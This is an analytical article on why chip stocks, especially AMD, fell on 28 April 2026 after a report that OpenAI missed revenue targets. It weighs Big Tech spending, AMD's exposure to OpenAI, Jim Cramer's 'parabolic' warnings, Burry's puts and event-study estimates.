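The upper total matches that in Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). Blockport's *Big Tech Boosts AI Cloud Revenue, Raises 2026 Capex* gave $630 billion to $650 billion, which is too low because the companies' own figures add up to more. On the morning of the fall, Edwards's *OpenAI CFO reportedly at odds with Sam Altman over missed revenue target* (2026) put AI capital spending for the year at $660 billion.

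Several of the companies also described a shortage of computing power. Gerut (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected the shortage to last through 2026 despite the extra spending. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, described "unprecedented internal and external demand for AI compute resources" and said that spending would "significantly increase" again in 2027. Google's cloud business had grown 63% in a year, and its unfulfilled contracts had nearly doubled in a quarter to $462 billion. The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* attributed the growth of Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses to thousands of outside customers.

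A shortage protects chipmakers when a customer cancels an order, because another waiting buyer can take it and the seller may lose only a few weeks. The four companies also planned to spend more in one year than OpenAI was thought to be spending in total by 2030.

But the $725 billion overstates how much they could help, because part of it reflects higher prices. Hood attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion to more expensive components, according to Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*, and Meta (2026) gave component prices as the main reason for its increase. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, singled out memory. Higher memory prices help Micron but leave less money for processors from Nvidia or AMD.

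Some of the spending was also for OpenAI. Microsoft ran Nvidia systems for the company, and Amazon had signed a partnership with it in February. If OpenAI needed less capacity, both companies might build less. Amazon was also selling more of its own chips, a business with revenue of $20 billion a year that was growing by more than 100%, according to Blockport. An Amazon data centre that replaced a cancelled OpenAI project might therefore contain far fewer chips from AMD or Nvidia.

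The statements best support the overreaction view for 2026 and 2027, when chips were in short supply. They are much weaker evidence for 2028 to 2030, when OpenAI's agreements with AMD and Broadcom would be fully under way and the shortage might be over. Investors who sold on 28 April had not yet heard the statements, but they did know the earlier plans of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which were nearly as large.

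### What a late or cancelled order would cost AMD

AMD lost about $19 billion of market value on 28 April. One can compare this with the profit it would have lost if OpenAI had taken its chips a year late or not at all. Since a dollar of future profit is worth less than a dollar today, the comparison uses present value:

present value = profit ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The calculation rests on these assumptions, of which only the first comes directly from the agreement:

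1. Volume: OpenAI would have bought the full 6 GW.
2. Timing: AMD would have delivered 1.5 GW a year for four years, with each year's profit arriving at the end of April from 2027 to 2030.
3. Revenue: AMD would have earned $15 billion per gigawatt, or $90 billion in all. Its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, had spoken only of "tens of billions of dollars".
4. Profit: AMD would have kept 25% of the revenue after costs and tax.
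5. Discount rate: investors wanted a return of 10% a year.
6. Delay: a late order moves every delivery back by 12 months and changes nothing else.
7. Replacement: no other customer takes the chips.
8. Warrant: the calculation ignores the shares that OpenAI would earn.

The yearly profit is 1.5 × $15 billion × 25%, or about $5.6 billion. Four years of this profit have a present value of $17.8 billion, all of which AMD would lose if OpenAI cancelled. If the profit came a year late, its present value would fall to $17.8 billion ÷ 1.1, or $16.2 billion, a loss of $1.6 billion.

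The revenue and profit figures are guesses, so the table also shows the calculation with lower and higher values. The high case implies total revenue of $150 billion, well above what Hu's phrase suggests.

| | Revenue per GW | Profit margin | Loss if a year late | Loss if cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $10 billion | 20% | $0.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Middle | $15 billion | 25% | $1.6 billion | $17.8 billion |
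| High | $25 billion | 30% | $3.2 billion | $35.7 billion |

AMD fell $11.41 a share, about what a cancellation would justify. Even in the high case, a one-year delay would have cost only about $2 a share.

A cancellation was hardly certain on 28 April, however, and investors should have marked the shares down only by the increase in its likelihood:

expected loss = rise in probability × loss if cancelled

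If the April report made a cancellation 20 percentage points more likely, the expected loss in the middle case is $3.6 billion, about a fifth of AMD's actual $19 billion fall. To justify the whole fall, investors would have had to go overnight from full confidence in the agreement to none. At its opening price that day, AMD had lost about $37 billion, more than a certain cancellation would cost even in the high case.

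If OpenAI cancelled, AMD's existing shareholders would lose less than the table shows, because OpenAI would not earn the 160 million AMD shares covered by its warrant. The existing shareholders would keep that part of the company, nearly 9% of the enlarged total. Compared with this smaller loss, the fall in AMD's stock looks even larger.

Investors may have expected more from OpenAI than 6 GW, though, such as repeat orders after 2030 or new customers who followed its example. The $64 billion they added to AMD's value in October 2025 is a rough measure of those wider hopes, and it already accounts for the warrant because AMD announced it the same day. The April fall is equivalent to a rise of 30 percentage points in the chance of losing that entire $64 billion. That is a large shift to base on one newspaper article, but not an absurd one. Even if investors were certain of a one-year delay,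 it would explain only about $6 billion of the fall.

AMD's price could therefore have reflected fear of cancelled orders if investors had counted on business well beyond the agreement, but it could not have reflected fear of a delay alone. Some investors may also have sold because of concerns about other customers, or for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

OpenAI did not cancel its AMD order. AMD booked its first MI450 revenue on schedule in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI was among the first users of the new systems, according to AktienCheck. In December, World Journal's *OpenAI營收踩煞車 AI股反彈踢鐵板 7,500億美元採購承諾牽動供應鏈* put OpenAI's purchase commitments up to 2030 at about $750 billion, still including the 6 GW from AMD. But AMD's shares fell nearly 8% during trading on 4 December after another report of disappointing revenue at OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles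 Nearly 8%*, and investors were again worried that OpenAI would delay or reduce its spending on computing power.

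## Jim Cramer's dot-com comparison and other warnings about the rally

AMD fell further on 28 April than fear of a late OpenAI order could explain. Some observers thought chip stocks had risen so far and so fast that their owners would have sold on almost any bad news. The best known was Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager who has presented *Mad Money*, an investing programme on the US business channel CNBC, since 2005. The Charitable Trust, a portfolio he runs and the CNBC Investing Club uses, owned some of the stocks he was discussing, including Arm and Broadcom.

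### Cramer's warnings before the Journal's article

Cramer complained about "parabolic" stocks. Strictly, the word describes a price that rises faster and faster, so that its chart curves upward, but in practice people use it for any very steep rise. The SOX gained about 2.2% a day on average from 31 March to 24 April, and at that pace it would have more than doubled from its March low by 20 May.

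A chart analyst writing for TheStreet Pro thought "parabolic" only partly described the rally. The SOX had fallen nearly 20% in February and March and about 5% in late April, and in the analyst's experience truly parabolic moves do not stop for a correction. AMD's jump came after the stock had traded sideways from October to mid-April.

Cramer had been giving the warning for months. On 20 January he told viewers that it might be time to take profits in parabolic stocks, according to Insider Monkey's *Jim Cramer Talked About These 16 Stocks and Market Froth*. Insider Monkey's *What You Missed on Mad Money* reported that by 14 April, two weeks into the rally, the Charitable Trust was selling as prices rose and investing no new money.

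On Monday 20 April Cramer said he would not chase Intel, AMD or the memory chip maker Sandisk. "When I buy stocks that are making parabolic moves, I tend to get hammered," he said, according to CNBC's *Jim Cramer warns against chasing 'parabolic' stocks*. The trust bought shares in the drug maker Johnson & Johnson that day, while other investors were selling them. Cramer explained that a portfolio needs a mix of "what's hot and what's not", according to Insider Monkey's *Jim Cramer's 17 Stock Calls*.

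Cramer returned to the subject on *Mad Money* on 27 April, a few hours before the Journal published its article, and called the parabolic moves "worrisome". Moneywise's *'Worrisome': Jim Cramer says chip stocks have gone 'parabolic'* (2026) reported that he had a list of 94 chip and data-centre companies whose shares had risen by at least 50% since 30 March. As a warning, he cited POET Technologies, a small chip company whose shares had risen from $5 to about $15 in April. They then fell 47% in one day on the news that Marvell would not be its partner.

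### The comparison with February 2000

Cramer told viewers that the SOX's only better month than April 2026 was February 2000, just before technology stocks collapsed. He was comparing the speed of the gains and did not predict another collapse. Moneywise noted that the SOX had also made large gains at other times without a crash afterward.

Published figures for April's gain disagree. IBTimes UK's *Jim Cramer Warns 'Parabolic' Chip Rally Signals Dot-Com Risks* put it at 37% "even after Tuesday's retreat", and Moneywise at roughly 30%. The SOX was up 38.6% for the month on Friday 24 April, then lost 1.0% on Monday and 3.6% on Tuesday:

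after Monday: 1.386 × 0.990 = 1.372, a gain of 37%

after Tuesday: 1.372 × 0.964 = 1.323, a gain of 32%

The 37% figure is therefore as of Monday's close, when Cramer made the comparison. April also had three trading days left, so he was comparing a partial month with full ones.

On the morning of 28 April, as chip stocks fell, Cramer said on another CNBC programme, *Squawk on the Street*, "Anything could've knocked them down. A feather could have knocked these stocks down." He called the stocks "just ridiculous right now".

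The case for this view starts with the large gains that owners could protect by selling. Someone who bought the SOX's members at the end of March had made almost 50% in under four weeks, and could sell at 5% below the top and still be far ahead. Such owners could lose much more by waiting than by selling early. Many of the latest buyers had bought only because prices were rising, so they had no reason to hold once the rise stopped. If enough owners think this way, minor news can cause a large fall, because each sale gives the others a reason to sell.

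The timing also fits, since Cramer gave his warnings before the Journal's article appeared and the SOX had already fallen 1.0% on Monday without any news about OpenAI.

But the claim that anything would have set off the fall is too strong, and one of Cramer's own observations counts against it. Over the weekend of 18 and 19 April, Iran went back on an agreement to open the Strait of Hormuz, which was serious news for the war and the world's oil supply. Cramer told viewers on the 20th that he had expected stocks to get "clobbered", yet the averages "barely blinked". The SOX rose that day and on each of the next four.

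A defender of Cramer's view could answer that prices were lower on the 20th, or that chip companies do not depend much on oil. Anyone who gives the second answer concedes that the subject of the news mattered. By the evening of the 28th, Cramer was giving the article more weight, calling OpenAI "one of the chief pillars" of the AI rally, according to Insider Monkey's *14 Stocks on Jim Cramer’s Radar*. Insider Monkey's *Jim Cramer Made A Big Prediction About OpenAI* also reported a post in which he said OpenAI might become less important to the AI industry.

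### Too little money for too many shares

Cramer also described a "two-tiered market" on 27 April, with investors putting nearly all their money into anything connected with data centres and ignoring the rest. "There's not enough money around to sustain all these moves," he said.

Taken literally, this is wrong about ordinary trading. When one investor buys Nvidia shares from another, the seller gets the cash and can buy something else with it, so the market has no less money than before. A company that sells new shares does take cash out of the market, at least until it spends the money. The Miami Herald's *Jim Cramer says Wall Street is one offering away from a hit* explained that investors usually pay for new shares by selling stocks they already own.

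OpenAI, Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX were all preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Cramer warned that a rising market "just might run out of money" if they all did so at once. The Miami Herald reported that he gave figures on 2 June, counting about $80 billion for Alphabet, which was selling new shares to pay for data centres, and about $100 billion each for Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Amazon. The total was $480 billion, and he asked whether the market had $500 billion in "spare change".

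Fortune (2026) cited a much larger figure, close to $4 trillion, for the three new listings alone. That is what the companies would be worth together, but investors would have to pay only for the shares on sale. By Cramer's figures, those shares came to about $300 billion, or 7.5% of the total, though early owners could sell more later.

The $480 billion is less than 1% of the value of the S&P 500, which was roughly $65 trillion in late April if Nvidia, at $5.2 trillion, made up 8% of it. But most shareholders have no spare cash, and those who must sell something to buy the new shares are likely to sell what has gone up most. Ano Kuhanathan of the credit insurer Allianz Trade described the new shares to Fortune as "a huge supply event". Even so, by early June investors had ordered more SpaceX shares than the company was offering.

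The argument about new shares is a weak explanation for the fall on 28 April. Cramer said the night before that the sales were "far enough away that I'm not fretting", according to Insider Monkey's *Jim Cramer’s 23 Stocks*. Missed targets would, if anything, make it harder for OpenAI to sell its shares soon, which should have slightly eased worries about supply. Stocktwits' *Will SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic Mega IPOs Break The Bull Market?* reported in May that Michael Burry, who was more pessimistic about chip stocks than Cramer, did not expect the three listings to mark the market's peak either.

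### Selling winners and buying them back

Cramer told viewers on 27 April to "trim some winners" and not to "chase the parabolic stuff". The next evening he said that professionals sell a little on each day of a parabolic move, then begin to buy the stock back if it drops 5% to 7% below the price of their first sale.

Because the rule measures the drop from the first sale price, a stock that keeps rising after that sale has to fall much further from its peak before the rule calls for buying. If an investor makes the first sale at $100 and the stock climbs to $130 before it turns, it has to fall about 27% or 28% from its peak to reach the buying range of $93 to $95.

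AMD rose almost 14% on Friday 24 April to close at $347.81, then fell 7.1% to about $323 by Tuesday's close. Somebody who sold at Friday's close could therefore already buy back at a lower price. Somebody who sold at Thursday's close, about $306, had to keep waiting, because the stock was still above that price after two days of losses.

If the stock never falls far enough, the investor misses the rest of the rise, and this had just happened to Cramer. In a 22 April segment on "The Stocks That Got Away", he admitted that his habit of trimming had led him to signal a sale of Sandisk, which then kept climbing, according to Benzinga's *Cramer Names 'The Stocks That Got Away'* (2026). Sandisk was up 300% for the year at that point and 557% by early June, so anyone who sold on 22 April missed a further gain of 64%.

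The trust's own trades followed the advice only in part. In the week of 20 April it sold some Broadcom shares that it had bought in September 2023, at a gain of 375%, but it still held others when Broadcom fell 4.4% on the 28th. Early in the week of 20 April it also bought Arm at about $173 a share, before most of that week's parabolic rise of nearly 41%. The trust was therefore probably still ahead on Arm even after the stock lost more than 8% on Monday 27 April, as IBTimes UK reported, and about 8% more on Tuesday. On 27 April Cramer was waiting for a dip to buy more.

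Cramer owned chip stocks, so in warning about them he was at least not talking up his own holdings. He did want lower prices to buy at, though, and told viewers on the 27th that he regarded falls of 5% or more in data-centre stocks as buying opportunities.

### Krinsky's and Burry's measurements

Jonathan Krinsky, who analyses price charts for the brokerage BTIG, similarly warned that the SOX was more than 40% above its 200-day average and that its relative strength index was near 82. Krinsky had already admitted to having been wrong on chip stocks.

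The 200-day average is the mean closing price of the last 200 trading days, a little over nine months. It moves slowly, so traders treat it as the trend and measure how far the price has run ahead:

distance = price ÷ 200-day average − 1

A large gap between a price and its average often worries traders because prices have tended to come back to the average. But the gap can also close without a fall in prices. If the SOX had stayed flat for 200 trading days, the average would have risen to meet it.

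The relative strength index, or RSI, runs from 0 to 100 and compares recent gains with recent losses, usually over 14 days:

RSI = 100 − 100 ÷ (1 + average gain ÷ average loss)

Traders call a stock or index "overbought" when its RSI is above 70. An RSI of 82 means the average gain is about 4.6 times the average loss. The SOX's RSI was below 100, even though the index had not had a losing day for more than three weeks, because the usual method never fully drops old losses. Each day it multiplies the previous average loss by 13/14 and adds a fourteenth of any new loss. After 18 gains in a row, about a quarter of the old average loss is still in the calculation.

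Benzinga put the RSI for SOXX at about 85 on Friday 24 April, its highest since January 2011. The RSI, the distance from the 200-day average and the 18-day streak all come from the same run of prices, so they are not separate warnings. An index that rises 48% in 18 days will score high on all of them. They show that the rise was extreme, which nobody disputed, but not when it would end. Krinsky's earlier mistake shows how hard the timing is to predict.

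Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, put money on the same idea. He also noted that SOXX was over 40% above its 200-day average, and argued that technical factors had driven the rise, which the companies' businesses did not support. After trading ended on 24 April, he told his readers that he had bought "a decent number" of SOXX puts with a strike price of $330, expiring in January 2027. He added that anyone who owned chip stocks should sell.

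A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike, until a certain date. If SOXX is below $330 when the put expires, the owner receives the difference. If it is above $330, the put expires worthless:

payment per share = $330 − price of SOXX, or zero if that is negative

The buyer pays for this right in advance. The table assumes a cost of $15 a share, a figure chosen only for illustration.

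| SOXX when the put expires | Payment per share | Result after the $15 cost |
|---|---|---|
| $455 (about its close on 27 April) | $0 | −$15 |
| $330 | $0 | −$15 |
| $315 | $15 | $0 |
| $250 | $80 | +$65 |

Burry could lose no more than he had paid for his puts, however high chip stocks went. An investor who bets on a fall more directly, by borrowing shares and selling them, has no such limit. Burry also did not have to wait until January to profit, because a put usually gains value as soon as the share price starts to drop, even if that price is still far above the strike.

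SOXX would have to fall about 27% from its 27 April close to reach Burry's strike price of $330. That would be a large fall, but much smaller than the dot-com crash, and it would leave SOXX above its 30 March low. The strike price was also close to the 200-day average, which was around $320 if SOXX stood 43% above it at Friday's close of about $460. Burry was in effect betting that chip stocks would return to their trend within nine months.

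He bought puts on Nvidia and on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. At the same time, he bought shares in Microsoft, Adobe, PayPal and the financial-data company MSCI, so he was not betting on a general crash either. Benzinga described the trade as a move from hardware to software.

### Cramer's view from April to November

On the evening of 28 April, within a day of his comparison with February 2000, Cramer stressed the differences. He agreed that there had been "too many parabolic moves", but said that the companies, unlike those of the dot-com era, were "real" and had sales, earnings and extraordinary prospects. He compared the sell-off to rain in a garden and said he worried more about a lack of rain.

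Cramer was gloomier on 11 May, when he compared the market with 1999. He said the difference this time was that the market "does not stop punishing the companies that disappointed". "The hated are over hated and the loved are over loved," he said. Abbott Laboratories, a large healthcare company, had lost 34% in 2026 after narrowly missing profit expectations, according to Miami Herald's *Jim Cramer has a stark message on the stock market for 2026* (2026). Chip companies had meanwhile supplied about 70% of the S&P 500's gain in market value that year.

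Cramer made his harshest statement on 8 June, after one of the SOX's worst days on record. He said that a parabolic stock without accelerating earnings was "pretty much done", and that it had to fall 50% and sometimes did not recover for years. Cooper (2026), in *Jim Cramer Warns*, accepted the rule but replied that it did not apply to the leading chip companies, because their profits were growing faster than their share prices. Micron's quarterly profit per share was on course to rise about fourfold in two quarters, from $4.78 to $19.15, while its stock had roughly tripled since the start of the year.

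Cooper's arithmetic is right, but it may be falsely reassuring for a company like Micron. Memory makers earn the most when memory is scarce and expensive, and their profits can shrink quickly once supply catches up. Their stocks can therefore look cheap relative to profits just when those profits are about to fall.

By the autumn Cramer sounded enthusiastic again. On 2 October he posted "Intel and Nvidia galloping .. Micron spot on," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cramer calls Intel, Nvidia, and Micron all at once* (2026). Intel, one of the stocks he had called too hot in April, then published a disappointing forecast and lost almost 48% in a month, Sen's *Jim Cramer Sees These 'Non-Magnificent' Tech Stocks Emerging as Market Leaders* reported in early November.

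Cramer's doubts had returned by 27 October, when he refused to give AI stocks the all-clear, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cramer on AI data centers* (2026). Money to build data centres was plentiful, and investors had ordered five times as many new Meta shares as the company was selling. Cramer wanted to hear a customer say that the chips were making money. On 3 November he said he would rather wait for "the crescendo" of the selling before putting much back into technology.

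On 5 November the SOX fell by as much as 11.2% because investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Cramer said that evening that the data-centre theme was "falling apart", but he rejected the comparison with 2000, Lange (2026) reports in *Jim Cramer Says the AI Sell-Off "Is Not Like 2000"*. He said investors in 2000 had bid up hundreds of worthless companies, whereas the companies falling now were "mostly lucrative", with "stocks that went too high", and he called the decline orderly. He was worried about debt, because CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, had borrowed billions, and he expected some such companies to fail.

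The November remarks are consistent with what Cramer said in April. His comparison to February 2000 was about how fast prices had risen, while the November remarks were about the companies' earnings, and he had made both points on 28 April. A profitable company's stock can still be far too expensive. His rule of 8 June is also consistent, since it exempts companies whose profits are accelerating.

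Cramer's remarks on the market's dangers are harder to reconcile. On 11 May he called the market harsher in one respect than that of 1999, but in November, after much larger losses, he called the decline orderly. In April he told viewers to begin buying after a fall of 5% to 7%, but in November, when many chip stocks had fallen much further, he recommended holding cash. Worries about debt and data-centre permits may justify the change, but an investor who had followed the April rule through the autumn would have bought too early.

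Cramer is on television most evenings and warned about parabolic stocks in January, April and June. With that many warnings, one was likely to come just before a fall. His 27 April warning was unusually well timed, but his 20 January warning came before chip stocks' largest gains of the spring.

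## How much of the fall the report explains

Jim Cramer's remark that a feather could have knocked chip stocks down implies that they would have fallen soon even without the Journal's report. The opposite view is that without the report, the SOX would have lost much less than 3.6% on 28 April. If the report was the main cause, the companies closest to OpenAI should have fallen most, and chip stocks should have behaved differently on Tuesday than on Monday. If the rally was ending anyway, the stocks that had risen most should have fallen most, and much of the selling should have started before the report.

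### Subtracting the wider market

The standard way to measure the effect of news on a share price is an event study. The analyst works out how far the stock would normally have moved, given what the whole market did that day, and subtracts this from the actual move. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

Beta is the average percentage move in a stock for each 1% move in the market. A stock with a beta of 2 has tended to fall 2% when the market fell 1%. Analysts estimate it from past prices:

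beta = covariance of the stock's and the market's returns ÷ variance of the market's returns

The S&P 500 lost 0.49% on 28 April. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Up 4%* lists a beta of 2.34 for Nvidia, and MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Trading Down 3.4%* lists 1.96 for AMD.

Nvidia: −1.63% − (2.34 × −0.49%) = −0.48%

AMD: −3.41% − (1.96 × −0.49%) = −2.45%

On these figures, the wider market accounts for about 70% of Nvidia's loss but less than 30% of AMD's. That leaves about $13 billion of AMD's $19 billion loss in market value unexplained by the wider market, still far more than a one-year delay to OpenAI's order would have cost AMD.

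The result depends on the beta, which changes with the period an analyst uses. On 17 April ChartExchange (2026) gave Nvidia a beta of 1.75 over one year and 2.07 over three. MarketBeat raised its beta for AMD from 1.96 to 2.40 in the week to 4 May.

| | Beta | Move the market accounts for | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, MarketBeat | 2.34 | −1.15% | −0.48% |
| Nvidia, ChartExchange, one year | 1.75 | −0.86% | −0.77% |
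| AMD, MarketBeat, 28 April | 1.96 | −0.96% | −2.45% |
| AMD, MarketBeat, 4 May | 2.40 | −1.18% | −2.23% |

The lower beta is probably the better guide for Nvidia. In *Nvidia*, Kawa described the company in May as a "low-beta laggard" among AI stocks and said it had become less volatile than the VanEck chip fund.

A bigger problem is that chip stocks are a large part of the market they are being compared with. They made up a record 41.9% of the value of the S&P 500's technology sector in April, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY*, and their share of the whole index had reached 18% by mid-May (Phillips, 2026, *Semiconductor Exposure in S&P 500 Hits 18%*). When chip stocks fall they pull the index down, and the formula then counts part of their own fall as the market's. Nvidia alone took about 0.13 percentage points off the S&P 500 that day. Multiplied by Nvidia's beta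 of 2.34, that comes to 0.3 points of its loss that the formula wrongly attributes to the market.

Chip stocks together probably took about 0.4 percentage points off the index, so the other companies in it fell by only about 0.1% on average. Using that 0.1% fall as the market return gives an abnormal return of about −1.4% for Nvidia and −3.2% for AMD. These figures are also rough, because the betas describe how the stocks move with the whole index, including chip stocks.

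AMD fell 3.4% and the SOX, an index of chip stocks, fell 3.6%. AMD therefore had no abnormal loss relative to other chip stocks, even though it was more exposed to OpenAI than most companies in the index. But if the article hurt every chip company, this comparison leaves out the loss they shared.

An abnormal return can also be due to chance. Researchers usually treat it as significant if it exceeds about two standard deviations of the stock's abnormal returns on ordinary days. AMD had gained almost 14% on Friday and lost 3.8% on Monday, so a further fall of 2% or 3% was not unusual for AMD that week. The fall was more unusual for popular stocks as a group. According to Wallstreetcn, a Goldman Sachs trading desk's basket of high-beta momentum stocks (volatile stocks that had recently done well) fell by as much as 2.4 standard deviations. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a fall that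 large would happen about once in 120 trading days, but large moves are more common in real markets.

The method also cannot separate the effects of different pieces of news. AMD's abnormal return includes the effect of everything that happened to AMD on 28 April, such as share sales by the investment firm ARK, which MarketBeat listed among the reasons for the fall.

### Before and after the article

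Judged by AMD and Arm alone, the article made no difference. AMD did slightly worse on Monday than on Tuesday. It lost 3.8% on Monday while the S&P 500 rose 0.12%, an abnormal return of about −4.0%, compared with −2.45% on Tuesday. Arm closed down more than 8% on Monday, according to Barchart's *Tech Earnings Optimism Powers Stocks Higher*, and lost about 8% on Tuesday.

But AMD had bad news of its own on Monday. Northland downgraded the stock, and its analyst Gus Richard set a price target of $260, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Northland Downgrades AMD to Market Perform* (2026). That was 22% below the day's closing price. The downgrade was Northland's first in 11 years of covering AMD, according to Lapshin's *Northland analysts downgraded AMD for the first time in 11 years*, although another firm, DA Davidson, had become more optimistic. Monday is therefore a poor example of how AMD would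 have traded without news.

However, Nvidia and Micron both rose on Monday and fell on Tuesday, which suggests that the report contributed to the fall. Micron's rise was helped by Melius Research, which began covering it on Monday with a buy recommendation. Some chip stocks rose on Monday while others fell, but all 30 members of the SOX fell on Tuesday, as one would expect after bad news about the whole industry's customers. This could also happen without such news, if selling that began with the most overheated stocks spread to the rest.

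The article came out while US exchanges were closed, so the change from Monday's close to Tuesday's opening is the cleanest measure of the reaction. AMD's entire loss came overnight. It opened 6.8% lower, then rose 3.6% from its opening price by the end of the day. If its owners had mainly been waiting for an excuse to take profits, they would probably have kept selling after the opening. The SOX, however, kept falling until late morning. By then the article was more than 14 hours old, and some of the later selling probably had other causes.

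Investors in Asia could trade on the article first, since it appeared at about 10 am in Tokyo and Seoul. SoftBank, which owned about 11% of OpenAI, closed 9.9% lower in Tokyo, according to Capital Brief. But SoftBank also owns most of Arm, which had fallen 8% in New York, so SoftBank's shares would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

Chip stocks rose in Seoul, where the main index gained 0.39% as investors bought semiconductor and AI shares, according to Radiocor's *Japan shares close lower on BoJ rate hold and inflation fears* (2026). Korea's big chipmakers compete with Micron in memory, so their shares may have been catching up with Micron's gain on Monday, which came after Seoul had closed. Even so, Korean investors had more than five hours to sell in response to the article and did not treat it as a disaster for chip demand. Micron fell 3.9% in New York later that day.

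### Ties to OpenAI and earlier gains

OpenAI had no listed shares, so investors could bet for or against it only through other companies. Climateer Investing's *OpenAI-Linked Stocks Slump on Report of Startup Missing Targets* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg report that named Nvidia, SoftBank, Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave and AMD as the usual substitutes. The table adds Broadcom and ranks the companies by how much of their business or value depended on OpenAI, though the ranking is partly a matter of judgement.

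| | Main tie to OpenAI | Move on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Owner of about 11% | −9.9% (Tokyo) |
| Oracle | Landlord, with about half of OpenAI's planned computing spending | −4.0% |
| CoreWeave | Landlord | −5.8% |
| AMD | Chip supplier, with a warrant | −3.4% |
| Broadcom | Partner for OpenAI's own chips | −4.4% |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier and investor | −1.6% |
| Microsoft | Major backer and landlord | +1.0% |

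Shares in the companies with closer ties to OpenAI generally fell more. The rank correlation between ties and losses is 0.82, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and about 0 means they are unrelated. But with only seven companies, one debatable placing can change the result substantially. The table ranks Microsoft last because OpenAI was a small part of its very large business. Ranking it second, as one of OpenAI's biggest backers, would lower the correlation to 0.29.

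Oracle's fall is the best evidence that the article affected prices, because its shareholders had few gains to lock in by selling. Its shares were down 13.6% for the year during Tuesday's trading, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *OpenAI Report Sends Oracle, AI Stocks Spiraling* (2026). Even if Oracle tends to move twice as much as the market (a beta of 2), the market's fall would account for only one percentage point of its 4% loss. But Oracle had also fallen on each of the three previous days, so some of Tuesday's loss may have been a continuation of that decline.

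Oracle's bonds are also useful evidence because they had not risen with chip stocks. The yield on one bond rose by about 0.1 percentage points, a small move but three-quarters as large as the move on the day in December 2025 when Oracle announced higher spending, according to Wallstreetcn. Ten-year US government yields rose by only about 0.02 points, and profit-taking in chip stocks cannot explain the difference.

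Within the chip industry, earlier gains are the better guide to how far each stock fell. Benzinga's *Intel, Advanced Micro, And Texas Instruments Are Among Top 10 Large-Cap Gainers* (2026) reports that Arm rose 40.15% and AMD 23.06% in the week of 20 to 24 April. Nvidia rose only about 3% that week. On Tuesday Arm lost about 8%, AMD about 3.4% and Nvidia about 1.6%. AMD was also further above its 200-day average than Nvidia before the fall. On Monday evening AMD was 48% above its average and Nvidia 17%.

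Qualcomm fits as well. By Monday afternoon it was up 15.8% for the month, the smallest gain among seven chip companies that Benzinga listed, and on Tuesday it lost only 0.2%. It lost this little despite a new tie to OpenAI. Barchart reported that an analyst at TF International Securities said on Monday that the two companies were developing smartphone processors together. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom, Qualcomm, or TSMC* (2026) gives Qualcomm a much larger gain of 39.45% for the whole of April, but more than half of that came in the two days after the fall.

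Intel does not fit the pattern of larger earlier gains leading to larger falls, since it closed only 0.6% lower despite its huge gains. At one point in the day it had been down about 4%, about as much as AMD at that hour, and *Intel falls nearly 4% as investors lock in gains* (2026) attributed that loss to profit-taking. Earlier gains would have looked like a much better predictor then than they did at the close. Intel's small final loss is easier to explain by its lack of a major contract with OpenAI, or by the strong forecast it had just given.

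Ties to OpenAI don't explain the size of every fall. The equipment maker Applied Materials had no big agreement with OpenAI, but it lost 5.9%, more than Oracle, Broadcom or AMD. It had also lost more than 2% on Monday. Arm's 8% fall is also hard to attribute to its business with OpenAI, though investors may have worried that SoftBank would have to sell Arm shares to meet its commitments.

Most of the coverage was about AMD and Nvidia, but comparing them doesn't show whether the article caused the fall or the rally was already ending. AMD had closer ties to OpenAI and had gained more than Nvidia, so it should have fallen further under either explanation. The share price moves of Oracle and Intel support the first explanation, while those of Arm and Applied Materials support the second.

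### Oil, interest rates and Wednesday's results

US crude oil rose 3.7% to $99.95 a barrel on Tuesday, and Brent reached $111, Oninvest reported. Expensive oil raises inflation, which can keep interest rates high, and high rates reduce what investors will pay for profits expected many years from now. But oil had also risen more than 2% on Monday, when the S&P 500 set a record.

The ten-year government bond yield rose by about 0.02 percentage points on Tuesday, less than on Monday. If chip stocks were so sensitive that they lost 30% for each percentage point rise in yields, Tuesday's rise would have lowered their prices by 0.6%. The real effect was probably smaller, since Apple and Microsoft, whose value also depends heavily on distant profits, both rose by 1% or more.

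The Federal Reserve is a weaker explanation. Its meeting was to end on Wednesday, and traders saw no chance of a rate increase, according to Barchart. Some investors may have worried about what the Fed would say about later meetings, but they had known the date of this one for months.

Some investors may have sold on Tuesday out of caution before Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published results, which were due after trading closed on Wednesday. Stephen Colano of the advisory firm Integrated Partners called the drop "just partial profit taking out of caution", according to Oninvest. But Barchart attributed Monday's rise in stocks to optimism about technology earnings, and Radiocor gave the same reason for the rally in Seoul a few hours before New York opened on Tuesday. The upcoming results alone cannot explain why American investors turned cautious between Monday afternoon and Tuesday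 morning. The Journal's article can, because it gave them a new reason to doubt that the four companies' spending would pay off.

Corning's shares fell 8.9% after climbing steeply, even though its profits beat expectations and its forecast was in line with them, according to the *Stock Market Update*. The fall illustrates how profit-taking can lower a share price without news about OpenAI, but Corning sells optical fibre to data centres, so the *Wall Street Journal* article may have added to the loss.

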